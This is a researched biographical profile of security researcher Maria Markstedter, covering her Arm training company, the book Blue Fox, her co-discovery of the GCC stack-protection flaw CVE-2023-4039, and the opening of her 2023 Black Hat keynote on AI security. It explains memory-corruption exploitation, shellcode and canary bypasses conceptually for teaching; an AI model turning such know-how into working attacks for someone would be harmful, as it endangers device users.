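# Maria Markstedter: career in Arm security and work on AI security

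## Education, jobs and recognition in the public record

Maria Markstedter, known online as Azeria, is a German security researcher who specialises in software for Arm processors, the chips inside most phones. She founded the training company Azeria Labs in 2017, wrote the textbook *Blue Fox* (Wiley, 2023) and opened the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2023 with a keynote on artificial intelligence. She has also worked as a penetration tester and as a product executive at a start-up, and has judged proposals for conference talks.

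### What the work involves

Arm is a family of processor designs that Arm Ltd, of Cambridge, England, licenses to manufacturers for use in phones, routers, cameras and a growing share of laptops and servers. A processor executes instructions stored as numbers, and assembly language is a readable way of writing them. In A64, the instruction set of 64-bit Arm processors, `ADD X0, X1, X2` adds the numbers in two of the processor's storage slots, X1 and X2, and puts the sum in a third, X0. Most commercial programs are distributed as processor instructions, without the source code that the programmers wrote. Reverse engineering means working out from those instructions what a program does. Analysts use it to understand malicious software and to look for flaws in ordinary products.

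An exploit is input or code that uses a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name and copies in whatever the user types without checking the length. A longer name spills into neighbouring memory, which may hold the return address, the location of the instruction to run once the current function finishes. An attacker who overwrites that address chooses what the processor runs next. Exploit mitigations make such a flaw harder to exploit but don't remove it. A common one is the stack canary, a secret value that the program places between the name and the return address and checks before the function returns. An overflow that reaches the address will normally have changed this value, in which case the program stops.

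Markstedter's career rests on the fact that skill with one processor family carries over only partly to another. Most desktop computers have long used x86, which Intel introduced, and a specialist who reads x86 assembly fluently cannot simply start reading Arm assembly. In *How security leaders can help their teams avoid burnout*, a 2022 interview on Microsoft's security blog, she compared it to facing Spanish when you know only French.

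### Degrees and first jobs

The best evidence for her education is Offenburg University's *Alumna of the Graduate School is "Forbes Person Of The Year"*, which says she took both a bachelor's and a master's degree there in enterprise and IT security. The university, in south-west Germany, spells her surname Markstädter. It gives no graduation dates, but it places her *Forbes* award of December 2020 "just a few months" after the master's, so she must have finished that degree in 2020 or very shortly before. The year of the bachelor's degree is harder to determine. Her author biography, AbeBooks' *Maria Markstedter*, adds that the master's focused on cryptography and cryptanalysis, the making and breaking of codes, though the university does not mention this.

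Offenburg University also wrote that she worked as a security consultant during her studies. Markstedter herself is the main source for the rest of her early career. She was a penetration tester, someone organisations pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. In the Microsoft interview, she recalled hearing Marion Marschalek, a malware analyst, explain at a conference in that period how to reverse-engineer the computer worm Stuxnet. Markstedter "built up the courage" to ask Marschalek to teach her, and learned x86 assembly and malware analysis as a result. She then switched to Arm after noticing that far more of the devices around her ran on it than on x86.

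At that time, she said, Arm chips were used in phones and small connected devices. She had seen that the company was working on a 64-bit architecture and expected it to move into desktops and servers. She was proved right when Apple later switched its Mac computers to Arm chips, but she gave this account in 2022, when the outcome was already known.

In the same interview, she explained why she left her first employer, which she did not name. She said the firm sent its penetration testers to forensics incidents (investigations of what an intruder has done), even those who knew little about forensics. When she asked to take a forensics course, the firm refused to pay, in her account mainly because it feared that better-trained staff would leave. The employer's version is not on record, but her account fits what she did next, which was to build a company around training.

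Black Hat's (2023) announcement of Markstedter's keynote listed penetration testing, reverse engineering and threat intelligence among the fields she had worked in. Threat intelligence is the study of who is attacking whom, and how. The announcement gave no employers or dates for her work in these fields.

Conferences commonly print the biographies that speakers send them. In its instructions for proposing talks in Europe, Black Hat (2026) asks each speaker for a "publication-ready professional biography in third person". Other people may write or edit a keynote announcement, but when several conference pages repeat the same job history, they probably share one source. The university confirms Markstedter's degrees and her consulting work as a student. The evidence for her penetration testing and threat intelligence work comes from her own account and from biographies of this kind, though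 there is no particular reason to doubt them.

Unusually, Markstedter started Azeria Labs and joined Black Hat's European review board before she had her master's degree. She held both positions by 2019, when the organisers of the Hack In The Box conference introduced her as the company's chief executive in HITB's *Maria Markstedter*.

### Corellium

Markstedter was also Chief Product Officer of Corellium, a start-up that makes virtual Arm devices. These are programs that run on a server and imitate a phone or other gadget closely enough to start up its own operating system. A security tester can freeze a virtual device, look through its memory, crash it and restore it to its earlier state, none of which is easy with a physical phone. Without virtual devices, companies had to build physical laboratories or ship their hardware to a specialist site, according to Soo Jin Park's *Corellium*,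 an article for the investor Cisco Investments. Park names four people, not including Markstedter, who started the company in 2017: Amanda Gorton, Chris Wade, Stanislaw Skowronek and David Wang.

Markstedter's published biographies don't give the dates of her job at Corellium. Azeria Labs, her own company, mentions the job without a year, as did Black Hat in 2023. She had left by 28 June 2022, when Microsoft introduced her as Corellium's "former" Chief Product Officer.

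It is less clear when Markstedter became Corellium's Chief Product Officer. Her 2019 Black Hat biography, the university's article about the award and an undated speaker page, Embedded Online Conference's *Maria Markstedter*, do not mention Corellium. These omissions are weak evidence that she took the post around 2021, since short biographies omit things for many reasons. According to *Hayden Bleasel*, a page on the organisation-chart website The Org, Bleasel became Corellium's Chief Product Officer in 2021. If that is right, Markstedter could have held the title shortly before or shortly after him. She started at some point between 2017 and mid-2022, and any narrower range is a guess.

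Neither her duties in the role nor its dates are well documented. During those years, Apple sued Corellium, alleging that its virtual iPhones infringed copyright, and the company raised $25 million from investors in 2021. Cellebrite has since bought Corellium in a deal worth up to $200 million, which Paladin Capital Group, a Corellium investor, announced in *Cellebrite Completes Acquisition of Paladin Portfolio Company Corellium*. Nothing connects Markstedter to the sale.

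### The Black Hat Review Board

Black Hat holds conferences each year in the United States, Europe and Asia. The main part of each is the Briefings, a programme of research talks chosen by the Review Board. Black Hat set up the board with sixteen members to advise on strategy and help select the content (Black Hat, 2011).

According to Black Hat's *Call for Papers* (2018), board members assess each written proposal for uniqueness, expertise and accuracy, and question the researchers who sent it when a claim looks doubtful. New research, tools and vulnerabilities get priority, and product pitches are disqualified. The organisers also state that sponsors cannot buy a place in the Briefings. Board members sign confidentiality agreements because they see unpublished work.

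Black Hat's review board has two or three weeks to read most proposals because they arrive at the last minute, according to a reviewer's advice to prospective speakers. Selection matters considerably to applicants because a Briefing puts a finding in front of much of the profession. According to Black Hat (2025), the board picked more than 100 talks for that summer's Las Vegas event.

Markstedter's membership of Black Hat's review boards is one of the better-documented parts of her career, because Black Hat itself published the lists of members. Its 2019 European page, *Regional Review Board*, lists her and Marschalek, her former teacher. She is also on the 29-person Black Hat Europe list for 2020. Azeria Labs describes her as a member of both the European and US boards, and a Black Hat roster of 67 names confirms her US membership. The roster is undated, but an archived copy dates from April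 2024. It is the latest list found that includes her, and whether she still serves is unknown.

The date she joined the board is less certain. Her biography on AbeBooks says she has been a member "since 2017", the year she founded Azeria Labs, but Black Hat's European page confirms only that she was a member by 2019. The earlier date may well be correct.

A place on the list also doesn't show how much reviewing anyone did. In Insinuator's *Some Quick Tips for Submitting a Talk to Black Hat or TROOPERS* (2017), a board member described serving temporarily and only for specific tracks, or subject areas within the programme. Markstedter may have had a similar arrangement or a much broader one. Her membership does show that, while she was still a student, the organisers of a leading conference trusted her to judge whether research was new and accurate.

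### *Forbes* and *Der Spiegel*

*Forbes* put Markstedter on its "30 Under 30" list for Europe in 2018, in the technology category. Offenburg University and Black Hat both noted the listing. Alexandra Wilson wrote in *Forbes*, in an article reprinted in the *European Business Review*, that the year's European list had 300 people in ten categories. They ranged from pop musicians to company founders. *Forbes 30 Under 30*, a post by another honouree's company, Smartzer, repeats the magazine's description of its method, in which reporters vetted thousands of nominations and polled expert judges. A place on the list meant that journalists and their advisers thought someone young was doing notable work, but it did not require anyone to test a security finding.

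At the end of 2020, *Forbes* gave out cybersecurity awards for the first time and named Markstedter its Person of the Year. The Georgian business outlet BM.GE reprinted the text as *Forbes Cybersecurity Awards 2020* (2020). *Forbes* called her "a beacon of sense in the security world" during a chaotic year, and praised her for keeping up valuable training and research on the Arm chips in iPhones and other popular electronics. It added that her timing was good, because Apple had just committed its Macs to Arm with the M1 chip. Corellium won Best Product in the same awards, but *Forbes* did not link the two winners, which is one more reason for caution about assuming she worked there by then.

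The *Forbes* citation credits Azeria Labs with rooting out "severe security issues" but does not identify any, and it cites no paper, tool or technique. It also gives no criteria or judges for the award. The trade magazine CISO MAG gave nearly the same title to Mikko Hyppönen in *Cybersecurity Person of the Year 2020*. *Forbes*'s choice is good evidence that by 2020 she was well known beyond her specialism and that Arm security had become of interest to a general business magazine. It has little bearing on whether her technical work was original or correct. Other specialists can settle that only by examining the work, for instance by reproducing a flaw she reported or testing a method she taught.

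The general press continued to cover Markstedter after the 2023 keynote. The German news magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a profile of her career in January 2025.

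## Azeria Labs courses and the book "Blue Fox"

Markstedter founded Azeria Labs because Arm devices were spreading and, in the company's words, "nobody was looking very closely at how to secure them". Her 2019 biography for the Hack In The Box conference gives a narrower reason, which is that she wanted to supply teaching material on exploiting Arm software because there was little available.

She made the case at more length in *Introduction to ARM Assembly*, the opening tutorial on her Azeria Labs site. She wrote that connected devices with Arm chips were open to the same faults as PCs, including buffer overflows, and that attacks on these devices had become much more common. Yet x86 had more security specialists, although she considered Arm assembly perhaps the easiest assembly language in wide use. She guessed that this was because x86 had better guides, and she referred readers interested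 in x86 to two free ones, by the Corelan Team and Fuzzy Security. She gave no count of courses or books to support her guess, and she had a business interest in the shortage, though she was giving her own guide away.

### The free tutorials

Azeria Labs sells training and runs a website with free tutorials and practice environments. The site carries no advertising and relies heavily on small drawings.

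The tutorials begin with seven parts on 32-bit Arm assembly. Part 1 starts with voltages in a circuit, written as 0s and 1s, and works up to instructions. One example is the pattern `1110 0001 1010 0000 0010 0000 0000 0001`, which in assembly language is `MOV R2, R1`. This instruction copies the contents of register R1 into register R2 (registers are the processor's own storage slots). The fifth group, 0010, is binary for 2 and selects the destination, while the last group, 0001, selects the source.

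Parts 2 and 3 cover registers and the instruction set, and parts 4 and 5 cover memory. Arm processors do arithmetic only on registers, so adding one to a number in memory takes three steps: load the number into a register, add one, and store it back. Many x86 instructions can work on memory directly, so readers used to x86 have to learn to see those three steps as one operation. Part 6 explains how a program chooses between two paths. Part 7 covers the stack, the area of memory where functions keep local variables and return addresses.

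After that, the Azeria Labs tutorials turn to exploitation. The first ones cover shellcode, a short piece of machine code that an attacker slips into a program and gets the processor to run. The reader writes one version that waits for the attacker to connect and another that connects out to the attacker. The next tutorials cover memory corruption, stack overflows and return-oriented programming. When a system blocks newly inserted code from running, an attacker can use return-oriented programming to chain together fragments of code that the program already contains. Each fragment normally ends by jumping to an address from the stack, so the reader needs the material in part 7. The last tutorials cover the heap, the memory that a program requests while it runs, and end with the heap of the iPhone's operating-system kernel.

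Readers without an Arm device can follow along by downloading a ready-made virtual machine or using QEMU, a free program that imitates an Arm processor on an ordinary PC. In April 2019 Azeria Labs also released an early version of an online assembler, which translates instructions into machine code as the user types and highlights any zero bytes. Many functions that copy text treat a zero byte as the end of the text, so they may cut off shellcode that contains one.

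The free material is dated in one respect, its focus on 32-bit code. Markstedter wrote the assembly examples for the chip in the first Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, and the first release of the online assembler could not handle 64-bit code. The fundamentals still apply, but someone who finishes the series has to learn A64, Arm's 64-bit instruction set, before reading software for a current phone or Mac.

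### The paid courses

Azeria Labs sells its courses to businesses and government bodies, online or on site, for groups of at least ten. It also lists law enforcement agencies among its clients. Markstedter has taught at the security conferences Black Hat and Infiltrate, and the company says she has trained hundreds of engineers. Azeria Labs also runs short, free workshops for students.

According to Azeria Labs' *Services*, each participant gets a printed workbook and a practice system with the tools, scripts and exploit templates already installed. The exercises use real flaws in phones and connected devices. By the end, participants are supposed to have written "N-day" exploits, which target flaws that are already public, and bypassed a device's mitigations. These are the seller's descriptions, and no independent assessment of the courses has turned up. During one course, a participant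 and Markstedter found a flaw in a widely used compiler, a result that outsiders could check.

Markstedter could not always teach in person in the United States. In early 2025, she wrote on Bluesky, as Azeria, that she had received a US work visa and could accept training requests again.

### The plan of *Blue Fox*

When Microsoft interviewed her in June 2022, Markstedter said she had been working on a book for two years, to fill the same gap in teaching material "in a digestible format with lots of graphics". The alternative was Arm's own reference manual, which had about 8,000 pages when she began and 11,952 two years later, according to her introduction on O'Reilly's *Blue Fox* page. The larger figure includes extensions for Armv9-A, the newer generation of the architecture. Such a manual has to describe every instruction, and she found that it could be "both overwhelming and discouraging"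 for someone who only wanted to read a program.

In the opening of Part I of *Blue Fox*, Markstedter (2023) addressed x86 veterans who want to keep up, people who hunt for flaws or study malware, and relative beginners who now need more detail.

*Blue Fox* (Markstedter and Tait, 2023) has twelve chapters and 480 pages. Part I, "Arm Assembly Internals", has eight chapters and fills about 300 pages, more than two thirds of the main text. It prepares the reader for Part II, "Reverse Engineering", which is about 130 pages long. The Australian bookseller Abbey's prints the full table of contents in its entry for the book.

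Chapter 1 explains how source code becomes machine code and how an analyst reverses the process. Chapter 2 spends nearly fifty pages on ELF, the file format for Linux programs. An ELF file holds the program's instructions and data in separate sections, along with tables that specify where to load them and which outside libraries the program needs. An analyst who knows the layout can find the code and often the names of the library functions it calls. Chapter 3 covers the parts of an operating system that a program depends on, such as processes, system calls (requests to the kernel) and memory protections. It includes address space layout randomisation, which places code and data at unpredictable addresses so that an attacker can't know them in advance.

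Chapter 4 introduces the Arm architecture, including its registers, privilege levels and separate execution states for 64-bit and 32-bit programs. The next four chapters cover the instructions for arithmetic and logic, memory access, conditional execution, and control flow. These chapters are the core of the book, at about 175 pages. Chapter 5 takes up 66 of those pages, with more than twenty on multiplication. Markstedter treats the 32-bit and 64-bit instruction sets side by side, which makes the book much broader than the free tutorials. Chapter 8 ends Part I with functions, including the rules on which registers carry a function's inputs and result.

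In Part II, the reader first sets up a real or emulated Arm system and learns to run a device's firmware without the device. Chapter 10 covers static analysis, or examining a program without running it. It introduces disassemblers, which turn machine code into assembly, and decompilers, which try to reconstruct source code. It then analyzes compiled code to identify an `if` statement, a division and a `for` loop. Chapter 11 covers dynamic analysis, in which the reader runs the program under a debugger, stops it at chosen points and looks at its registers and memory. In one exercise, the reader debugs a memory corruption. Chapter 12 applies both methods to malware for Arm-based Macs, including tricks it uses to detect a debugger or a virtual machine.

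### Reading a short function

The function below is an illustration and does not come from the book, but chapters 5, 7 and 8 cover everything in it.

```
    add  w0, w0, w1
    cmp  w0, #10
    b.le done
    mov  w0, #10
done:
    ret
```

By convention, the caller puts the first two inputs in `w0` and `w1`, and the function returns its result in `w0`. `w0` and `w1` are the lower 32 bits of the 64-bit registers `x0` and `x1`.

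With inputs 7 and 5, the `add` instruction puts their sum, 12, into `w0`, overwriting the 7. `cmp` then subtracts 10 from 12 and discards the result, but sets single bits called condition flags to record whether the result was zero, was negative, or overflowed. `b.le`, which means "branch if less than or equal", jumps to `done` if the zero flag is set or if the negative and overflow flags differ. Neither is true here, because 12 is greater than 10, so the processor continues to `mov`, which puts 10 into `w0`, and the function returns 10. With inputs 3 and 4, the sum is 7, so the jump skips the `mov` and the function returns 7.

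The analyst now works back to the source. The line that sets the value to 10 runs only when the jump does not happen, so the programmer's condition was the reverse of the one in the assembly: greater than 10. In the C language the function could have been:

```c
int add_capped(int a, int b) {
    int sum = a + b;
    if (sum > 10)
        sum = 10;
    return sum;
}
```

The code adds two numbers and caps the result at 10. The names are invented, since these instructions don't preserve the originals. The type `int` is better supported, because the `le` condition compares signed numbers, which can be negative. For unsigned numbers, a compiler would normally have used `ls`.

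That detail matters to someone looking for flaws because the function has an upper limit but no lower one, so −20 and 5 give −15. Very large inputs are worse because their sum can overflow. The sum of 2,147,483,647 and 1 does not fit in a signed 32-bit integer, so the `add` instruction wraps it round to −2,147,483,648, which passes the check. If the calling program then uses the result as the number of bytes to copy, it may read that negative number as a huge positive one, far above the limit.

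### Authors and publication date

The bookseller Abbey's lists Matt Tait as the book's second author, and another bookseller, Complete Book, lists him first, as Tait and Markstedter (2023), *Blue Fox*. He would have been a plausible co-author. According to Lawfare's *Matt Tait*, he has been Chief Operating Officer of Corellium, where Markstedter was also an executive, and earlier worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ and for Project Zero, Google's team that looks for security flaws.

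The finished book gives no sign of Tait's involvement. O'Reilly names Markstedter as the only author, and the "About the Authors" page covers only her. In her acknowledgments, she thanked Patrick Wardle, a specialist in Mac malware, for contributing chapter 12, but did not mention Tait.

An old catalogue record probably explains the confusion. The Australian bookshop Readings still lists *Blue Fox* under Markstedter and Tait, with the published book's ISBN but a different subtitle, 400 pages and a date of 25 February 2021. Tait's name is in the entry's web address, and the description does not include a chapter on Mac malware. He was most likely part of an early plan for the book, and booksellers' databases kept his name after the plan changed. There is no evidence that he wrote any of the published text.

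The same record suggests that the book came out about two years late, and Markstedter thanked her editors for their patience with her "insufferable perfectionism". Her biography on the Azeria Labs site dates publication to 2022, which is almost certainly wrong, because she told Microsoft in June of that year that the book was still "about to be published", and O'Reilly gives April 2023. Perhaps she wrote the biography when she still expected the book to appear in 2022. The Taiwanese bookseller Tenlong and Complete Book both list Markstedter (2023), *Blue Fox*, under 11 April, while Abbey's gives 21 April. A third party's copy of the book's promotional site, *Arm Assembly & Reverse Engineering*, announces worldwide release on 9 May, so copies reached some countries later still.

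### Translations and reception

Markstedter said on Bluesky that the Korean translation of "Blue Fox" came first. She had received a Chinese translation by early 2025, and she said a Polish edition was also in preparation. The publisher Piter has a biography of her in Russian, which suggests there is also a Russian edition.

No signed review of the book has turned up. The online shop desertcart has buyers' comments on *Blue Fox* under masked names, and nearly all are positive. One buyer had been unable to follow most earlier books on reverse engineering once they reached assembly, but found this one's introduction gentle. Another called it a good introduction but wanted more depth, and warned that "it might not provide much for seasoned engineers", which fits a book mostly about fundamentals. One commenter admitted to not knowing what was in the book, and such comments are weak evidence in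 any case.

The manuscript's reviewers are a better reason to trust its accuracy. Markstedter thanked four technical reviewers for going through every chapter. The promotional site described Jon Masters as a computer architect at Google who had helped write specifications for Arm servers, and Maddie Stone as a researcher at Project Zero. Matthias Boettcher, a research engineer at Arm, had supervised Markstedter's master's thesis there. Daniel Cuthbert led security research at the bank Santander. Markstedter chose the reviewers herself and knew some of them well, so the review was not blind, but two of them specialized in designing Arm processors and were well placed to catch errors about them.

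### *Red Fox*

Markstedter originally planned a single volume that would also teach exploitation. She wrote in the introduction that she and the publisher divided it after realising that covering everything properly would take about 1,000 pages. *Blue Fox* covers analysis, while *Red Fox* was to take the attacker's perspective and cover common vulnerability patterns, the internals of exploit mitigations, and ways to bypass them. She put analysis first because people need to be able to read the code before they can write exploits.

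*Blue Fox Arm Assembly Internals and Reverse Engineering(ARM逆向)读书笔记*, a reader's notes in Chinese on the first book, lists the subtitle of the second, *Red Fox*, as *Vulnerability Analysis and Exploit Mitigation Internals for Mobile and IoT* and its expected publication date as 29 May 2024. In early 2025, Azeria wrote on Bluesky that she was still working on *Red Fox* and planned to finish it that year. She planned to write it as an exchange between the defender from the first book and a hacker, with each new mitigation followed by a way to bypass it. There is no sign that it has been published, and her company's undated services page offers only *Blue Fox*.

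## Research on Arm defences and the 2023 GCC flaw

Markstedter has also done research on exploit mitigations with Arm itself. Azeria Labs says this work took place in Cambridge but gives no dates or results, and no paper from it has been found. Her master's thesis, which an Arm research engineer supervised, may have been part of this research. According to the Embedded Online Conference, she also worked with Arm to show developers how to defend their programs. She wrote an article on the subject for Arm's website.

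### Advice to device makers

Markstedter wrote the undated article *Arm Exploit Mitigations* for Arm between 2018 and early 2023, since it mentions research from 2018 and describes her books as still to come. She had started the Azeria Labs blog to help researchers find flaws in connected devices, and came to see that manufacturers were also leaving the available defences switched off. Many could be turned on with "just a couple of command-line options in a build script", yet even major brands often shipped devices without them.

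Her main example was a smart home hub in which Cisco's Talos division had found 20 vulnerabilities in 2018. That is good evidence that such products contain flaws, but it doesn't show how many lack mitigations. Her only evidence on that point is her own experience and her conversations with developers, some of whom had never heard of these defences and others of whom worried that they would slow a product down.

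Markstedter did not think careful programming would be enough, because products contain millions of lines of old and third-party code. Developers can also make mistakes when fixing code. For example, the C function `strcpy` copies text without checking whether it fits. A developer can replace it with `strlcpy`, which takes a maximum length, but supply the wrong length.

The article recommends several defences and explains why they are needed together. Execute Never (XN) marks areas of memory as data, so the processor refuses to run code that an attacker has placed there. Attackers responded with return-oriented programming, which relies on existing code fragments. Address space layout randomisation makes those fragments harder to find, so an attacker may need another flaw that reveals an address. Arm's Pointer Authentication can also sign a return address before the program stores it and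 check the signature before the program uses it. Markstedter put the performance overhead at less than 0.5 percent, although she conceded that one of the patches for Spectre, a processor flaw, had slowed machines considerably. Signing requires an Armv8.3-A or later processor, so a compiler option cannot add it to an older chip.

She suggested that developers unsure where to start use PSA Certified, a framework Arm created for designing secure devices and having outsiders evaluate them. Arm had an interest in that recommendation, but the individual defences she chose are standard, and she would have had little reason to choose others elsewhere.

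Markstedter covered similar ground in *Defending against Hackers*, a one-hour talk for embedded developers, and then took written questions. One viewer objected to a table showing that small real-time operating systems mostly lacked these defences. He argued that such systems are safer than Linux because few attackers know them and an attack on one rarely works on another. Markstedter replied that attackers had already targeted industrial control systems and smart grids that use these operating systems. Her answer is convincing for valuable targets, which are worth the effort of studying an unusual system, but less so for cheap gadgets.

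Another viewer was writing everything in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. She approved but warned him against "a false sense of security", because the device would probably still contain components written in other languages and Rust does not prevent logic errors.

### How a stack canary works

On a 64-bit Arm processor, the `bl` instruction calls a function and puts the return address in register `x30`. A function that calls another must first save this address on the stack, because the second `bl` overwrites `x30`. It also saves other registers that its caller will need again. Before finishing, it loads the saved values back, and the `ret` instruction jumps to the address in `x30`. While the return address is on the stack, a stray write can change it like any other data in memory.

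Suppose a function has a 16-byte buffer for text from a user. A compiler with stack protection switched on should arrange the function's memory roughly like this:

```
higher addresses    saved registers, including the return address
                    canary (8 bytes)
lower addresses     buffer (16 bytes)
```

Copying starts at the buffer's lowest address and moves upwards. If the program copies 40 bytes without checking the length, the first 16 fill the buffer, the next eight overwrite the canary, and the last 16 overwrite the saved registers.

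Before it returns, the function compares the canary on the stack with the original, which the program keeps elsewhere. The two no longer match, so the function calls an error routine that ends the program. The attacker has caused a crash but has not gained control. Writing as Azeria, Markstedter noted that attackers often need another bug to get past this defence. A bug that leaks the canary would be enough, because the attacker could then write the correct value back.

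### The gap in GCC

In 2023 Markstedter and Tom Hebb, of Meta's Red Team X, found a flaw in how GCC, the free compiler used to build much of the world's Linux software, implemented this protection. They found it during one of her courses on exploiting Arm software and disclosed it on 12 September, about a month after her Black Hat keynote. It is listed as CVE-2023-4039 in the public catalogue of security flaws.

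The hole concerned variables whose size the program sets while it is running. In C, the difference can be as small as this:

```c
char a[16];   /* size fixed when the program is compiled */
char b[n];    /* size set when the function runs */
```

The compiler knows how much room `a` needs and reserves it in advance. It cannot know `n`, so the program makes room for `b` later, at the low end of the stack. The C function `alloca` reserves memory in the same way. Richard Sandiford (2023), in *aarch64*, the patch that closed the hole, included a diagram of how GCC had been arranging memory on 64-bit Arm. Simplified, and with the canary added, it looks like this:

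```
higher addresses    the calling function's memory
                    canary
                    fixed-size variables, such as a
                    saved registers, including the return address
lower addresses     run-time-sized variables, such as b
```

Too much input for `a` overflows upwards into the canary, and the check detects it. The function's own return address lies below `a`, so the overflow doesn't reach it. If `n` is 16, `b` is the same size as `a`, but too much input for `b` runs into the saved registers, including the return address, before it reaches the canary. If the overflow stops before the canary, the check passes and the function returns to an address that the attacker may have chosen.

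A much longer overflow would continue through the fixed-size variables, change the canary and stop the program. That may be one reason the gap lasted so long, since in a crude test with far too much input, the protection would have appeared to work.

GCC's basic stack protection setting deliberately adds a canary to functions that call `alloca`, but the flaw left these functions, among others, without proper protection. LWN's *A GCC -fstack-protector vulnerability on arm64* (2023) includes the argument that variables sized at run time are, if anything, more prone to overflow than others. They are nearly always arrays, whereas many fixed-size variables are single numbers or pointers that never receive data of varying length.

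Still, an attacker could exploit the gap only if the program also contained a separate bug that let someone overflow one of these variables. The Linux kernel should not have been affected, because it no longer uses variable-length arrays, as the kernel developer Kees Cook pointed out. According to *CVE-2023-4039 gcc*, an entry by Guilherme de Almeida Suckevicz (2023) in the bug tracker of the Linux company Red Hat, Arm examined GCC for 32-bit Arm and the compiler Clang for 32-bit and 64-bit Arm, and believed that none of them had the problem.

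Markstedter's advice to combine defences also applies here. On a chip that supports return address signing, a program built to use it would normally have detected the altered address even though the canary was unchanged.

### What the discovery says about her expertise

The GCC report is the strongest public evidence of Markstedter's technical ability, because other specialists had to check it before acting on it. Arm accepted the report and changed the compiler. The flaw affected every GCC release for 64-bit Arm, and recognising it required knowing where compiled functions save registers, the kind of detail she teaches.

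MITRE's *CVE-2023-4039* (2023), the official catalogue entry, credits Hebb and Markstedter as the finders. Markstedter announced the flaw as a joint discovery and referred readers to Hebb's write-up. The shared credit doesn't show who first noticed the problem or how much each contributed to the analysis. A single discovery also can't establish a long record of original research, and Markstedter's other work with Arm has produced nothing comparable that outsiders can test.

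### Vulnerability or missed hardening?

GCC's developers accepted that the protection had failed but objected to calling the failure a vulnerability. Sandiford, an Arm engineer, posted his patches to the GCC mailing list on the day of disclosure. Eighty minutes later, Siddhesh Poyarekar, another GCC developer, replied that the flaw was "a legitimate missed hardening" but perhaps did not deserve a CVE number, since it would not make a correct program exploitable.

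GCC was already drafting the security policy that Poyarekar's reply referred to, so it did not invent the distinction for this case. GCC adopted the policy three weeks later, on 4 October 2023. Under the policy, when a feature such as stack protection works imperfectly, GCC does not treat that as "a vulnerability in itself". That December, Poyarekar (2023), in *SECURITY.txt*, proposed deleting "exploitable" from a passage on hardening, because readers might think it meant that missed hardening was a lesser kind of vulnerability. GCC made the change.

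Red Hat largely agreed. It rated the issue medium and closed its entry in November 2023 with the status "NOTABUG". Red Hat (2024) later explained the reasoning using the example of a different feature, source fortification, which limits the harm from buffer overflows. If the compiler fails to add it, an application loses some protection but gains no new vulnerability, so developers can fix the compiler without urgency.

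Arm, which issued the CVE number, disagreed. The CVE entry is now marked "disputed" and includes GCC's objection. Both sides agree on what the compiler did, and GCC's reasoning is sound for a program that has no overflow bug. But people turn on stack protection because they expect some bugs to remain. In a program with a certain kind of overflow, the gap could let an attacker take control where the program would otherwise have crashed. Developers of such programs needed to know to rebuild them, and a CVE number is a practical way to tell them, whatever the fault is called.

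Arm rated the flaw 4.8 out of 10, or medium severity, which reflects the need for a second bug. The rating describes a complex attack that could come over a network without a password and would do limited harm to the secrecy and integrity of data. NIST's *CVE-2023-4039* (2023), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, has the same ratings. A real attack could do more damage than the score indicates, depending on the program and the overflow. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded that a proof of concept existed, one step below active exploitation on its scale.

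### The repair

Sandiford's fix moves the saved registers above the fixed-size variables whenever stack protection is on, and places the canary between them. An overflow from a fixed-size or dynamically sized variable then has to cross the canary before it reaches the return address. In one of his tests, a 256-byte array occupies bytes 8 to 263 of the function's memory, the canary takes bytes 264 to 271, and the saved registers begin at byte 272.

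The work took 19 patches, partly because Sandiford found a second fault along the way. He wrote that only a handful of the patches should affect the code GCC produces. Operating systems leave an inaccessible guard page beyond the end of the stack, so that a program that runs out of stack space crashes before it damages other memory. A very large reservation could jump over the guard page. To prevent this, GCC can reserve space in smaller steps and write to memory at each one. On 64-bit Arm it could miss one of these writes, but only in a function call with about 8,192 eight-byte arguments, which no realistic program would make. With the new layout, just over 64 kilobytes of local variables would have been enough to trigger the second fault, so Arm had to repair both faults together.

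The order of variables in memory matters on other processors too. *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?* (2024) tested GCC and Clang on x86-64 and found that the compiler's stack layout significantly affected how many overflows canaries caught. Clang did better overall. The paper also tested shadow stacks, which keep a protected second copy of each return address. On their own, shadow stacks caught significantly fewer of the sample overflows than canaries did.

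Fixing the compiler did not fix programs already built with it, so developers had to recompile them and get the new versions to users. Sandiford put the fix into all of GCC's active branches at once and prepared versions for releases as old as GCC 7, but distributors adopted it on their own schedules. Debian (2025) added it to Debian 12's GCC 12 package in a revision dated April 2025, 19 months after disclosure. In October 2026 the catalogue entry listed affected Siemens products, including industrial controllers and network equipment that needed newer firmware to fix the flaw.

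## The turn to AI security: the 2023 Black Hat keynote and after

The first sign of Markstedter's interest in AI is a 2023 Bluesky post. Writing as Azeria, she asked if anyone knew "someone who works on AI safety research" and said she was looking for people to contact. AI safety research is about keeping AI systems from causing harm, whether or not anyone is attacking them. AI security, which became her subject, is mostly about attackers who steal from these systems, mislead them or turn them against their users.

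Her next post announced that she would give the Black Hat keynote. She may have accepted the invitation before she asked her question, so the posts don't show whether her interest in AI led to the keynote or resulted from it.

Black Hat announced the talk on 6 July 2023 under the title "Guardians of the AI Era: Navigating the Cybersecurity Landscape of Tomorrow". The other three keynote speakers were government officials, two American and one Ukrainian. Markstedter was an experienced security specialist but new to AI. The announcement described her Arm blog and earlier jobs but no work on AI, and no earlier publication by her on the subject has been found.

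### The record of the talk

Markstedter spoke in Las Vegas on the morning of 9 August 2023, after an introduction by Black Hat founder Jeff Moss. A speakers' agency, All American Entertainment, lists a video of the keynote, but no published transcript has been found. The fullest written account is *Black Hat 2023 Keynote* (Crouse, 2023), which Crouse wrote for the news site TechRepublic using a colleague's recording.

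The press reports agree on her argument but not always on her words. Crouse quotes her as asking the audience to rethink "identity and asset management". SC Media's *Black Hat USA keynote* and Gately's *Black Hat USA* (2023) give the phrase as "identity access management", which fits the rest of the talk much better. BizTech admitted that an earlier version of its *Black Hat USA 2023* (2023) had misquoted her, and replaced the quotations.

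### The first iPhone

OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model, about eight months before the keynote. A language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Markstedter said ChatGPT's release took such tools "from the 1 percent to the 99". Microsoft had reportedly invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was rushing to add the technology to its products.

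She thought companies normally behave this way when a new technology appears, and that security suffers because it slows them down. She compared the AI models of the day to a "troubled teenager" who lies, makes things up and is unpredictable, but whom people trust. She joked that the teenager was thankfully in the safe hands of big technology companies racing for market share, which got a big laugh, according to Gately.

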